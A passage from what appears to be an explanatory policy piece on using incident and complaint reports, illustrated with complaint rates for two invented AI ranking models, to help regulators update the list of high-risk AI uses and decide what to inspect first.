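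The same data could help the Commission update the list of high-risk uses. They could also make complaints easier to interpret. The California report recommends a system in which developers must report harmful incidents and users may do so voluntarily. If 400 people complained about rankings by each of the two invented models, dividing the complaints by the number of rankings would give one complaint per 2,000 rankings for Model A and one per 1,000 for Model B, which would be a reason to inspect B first.

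Authorities would need to interpret even these rates carefully, because a rejected driver often doesn't know that an AI ranked the applications. But a mistake at this stage leads to an unnecessary inspection or a wasted discussion about the list, without automatically changing any company's legal duties. Authorities could therefore start with data that are still too rough for a presumption, and learn from the inspections how often the classifier is right.
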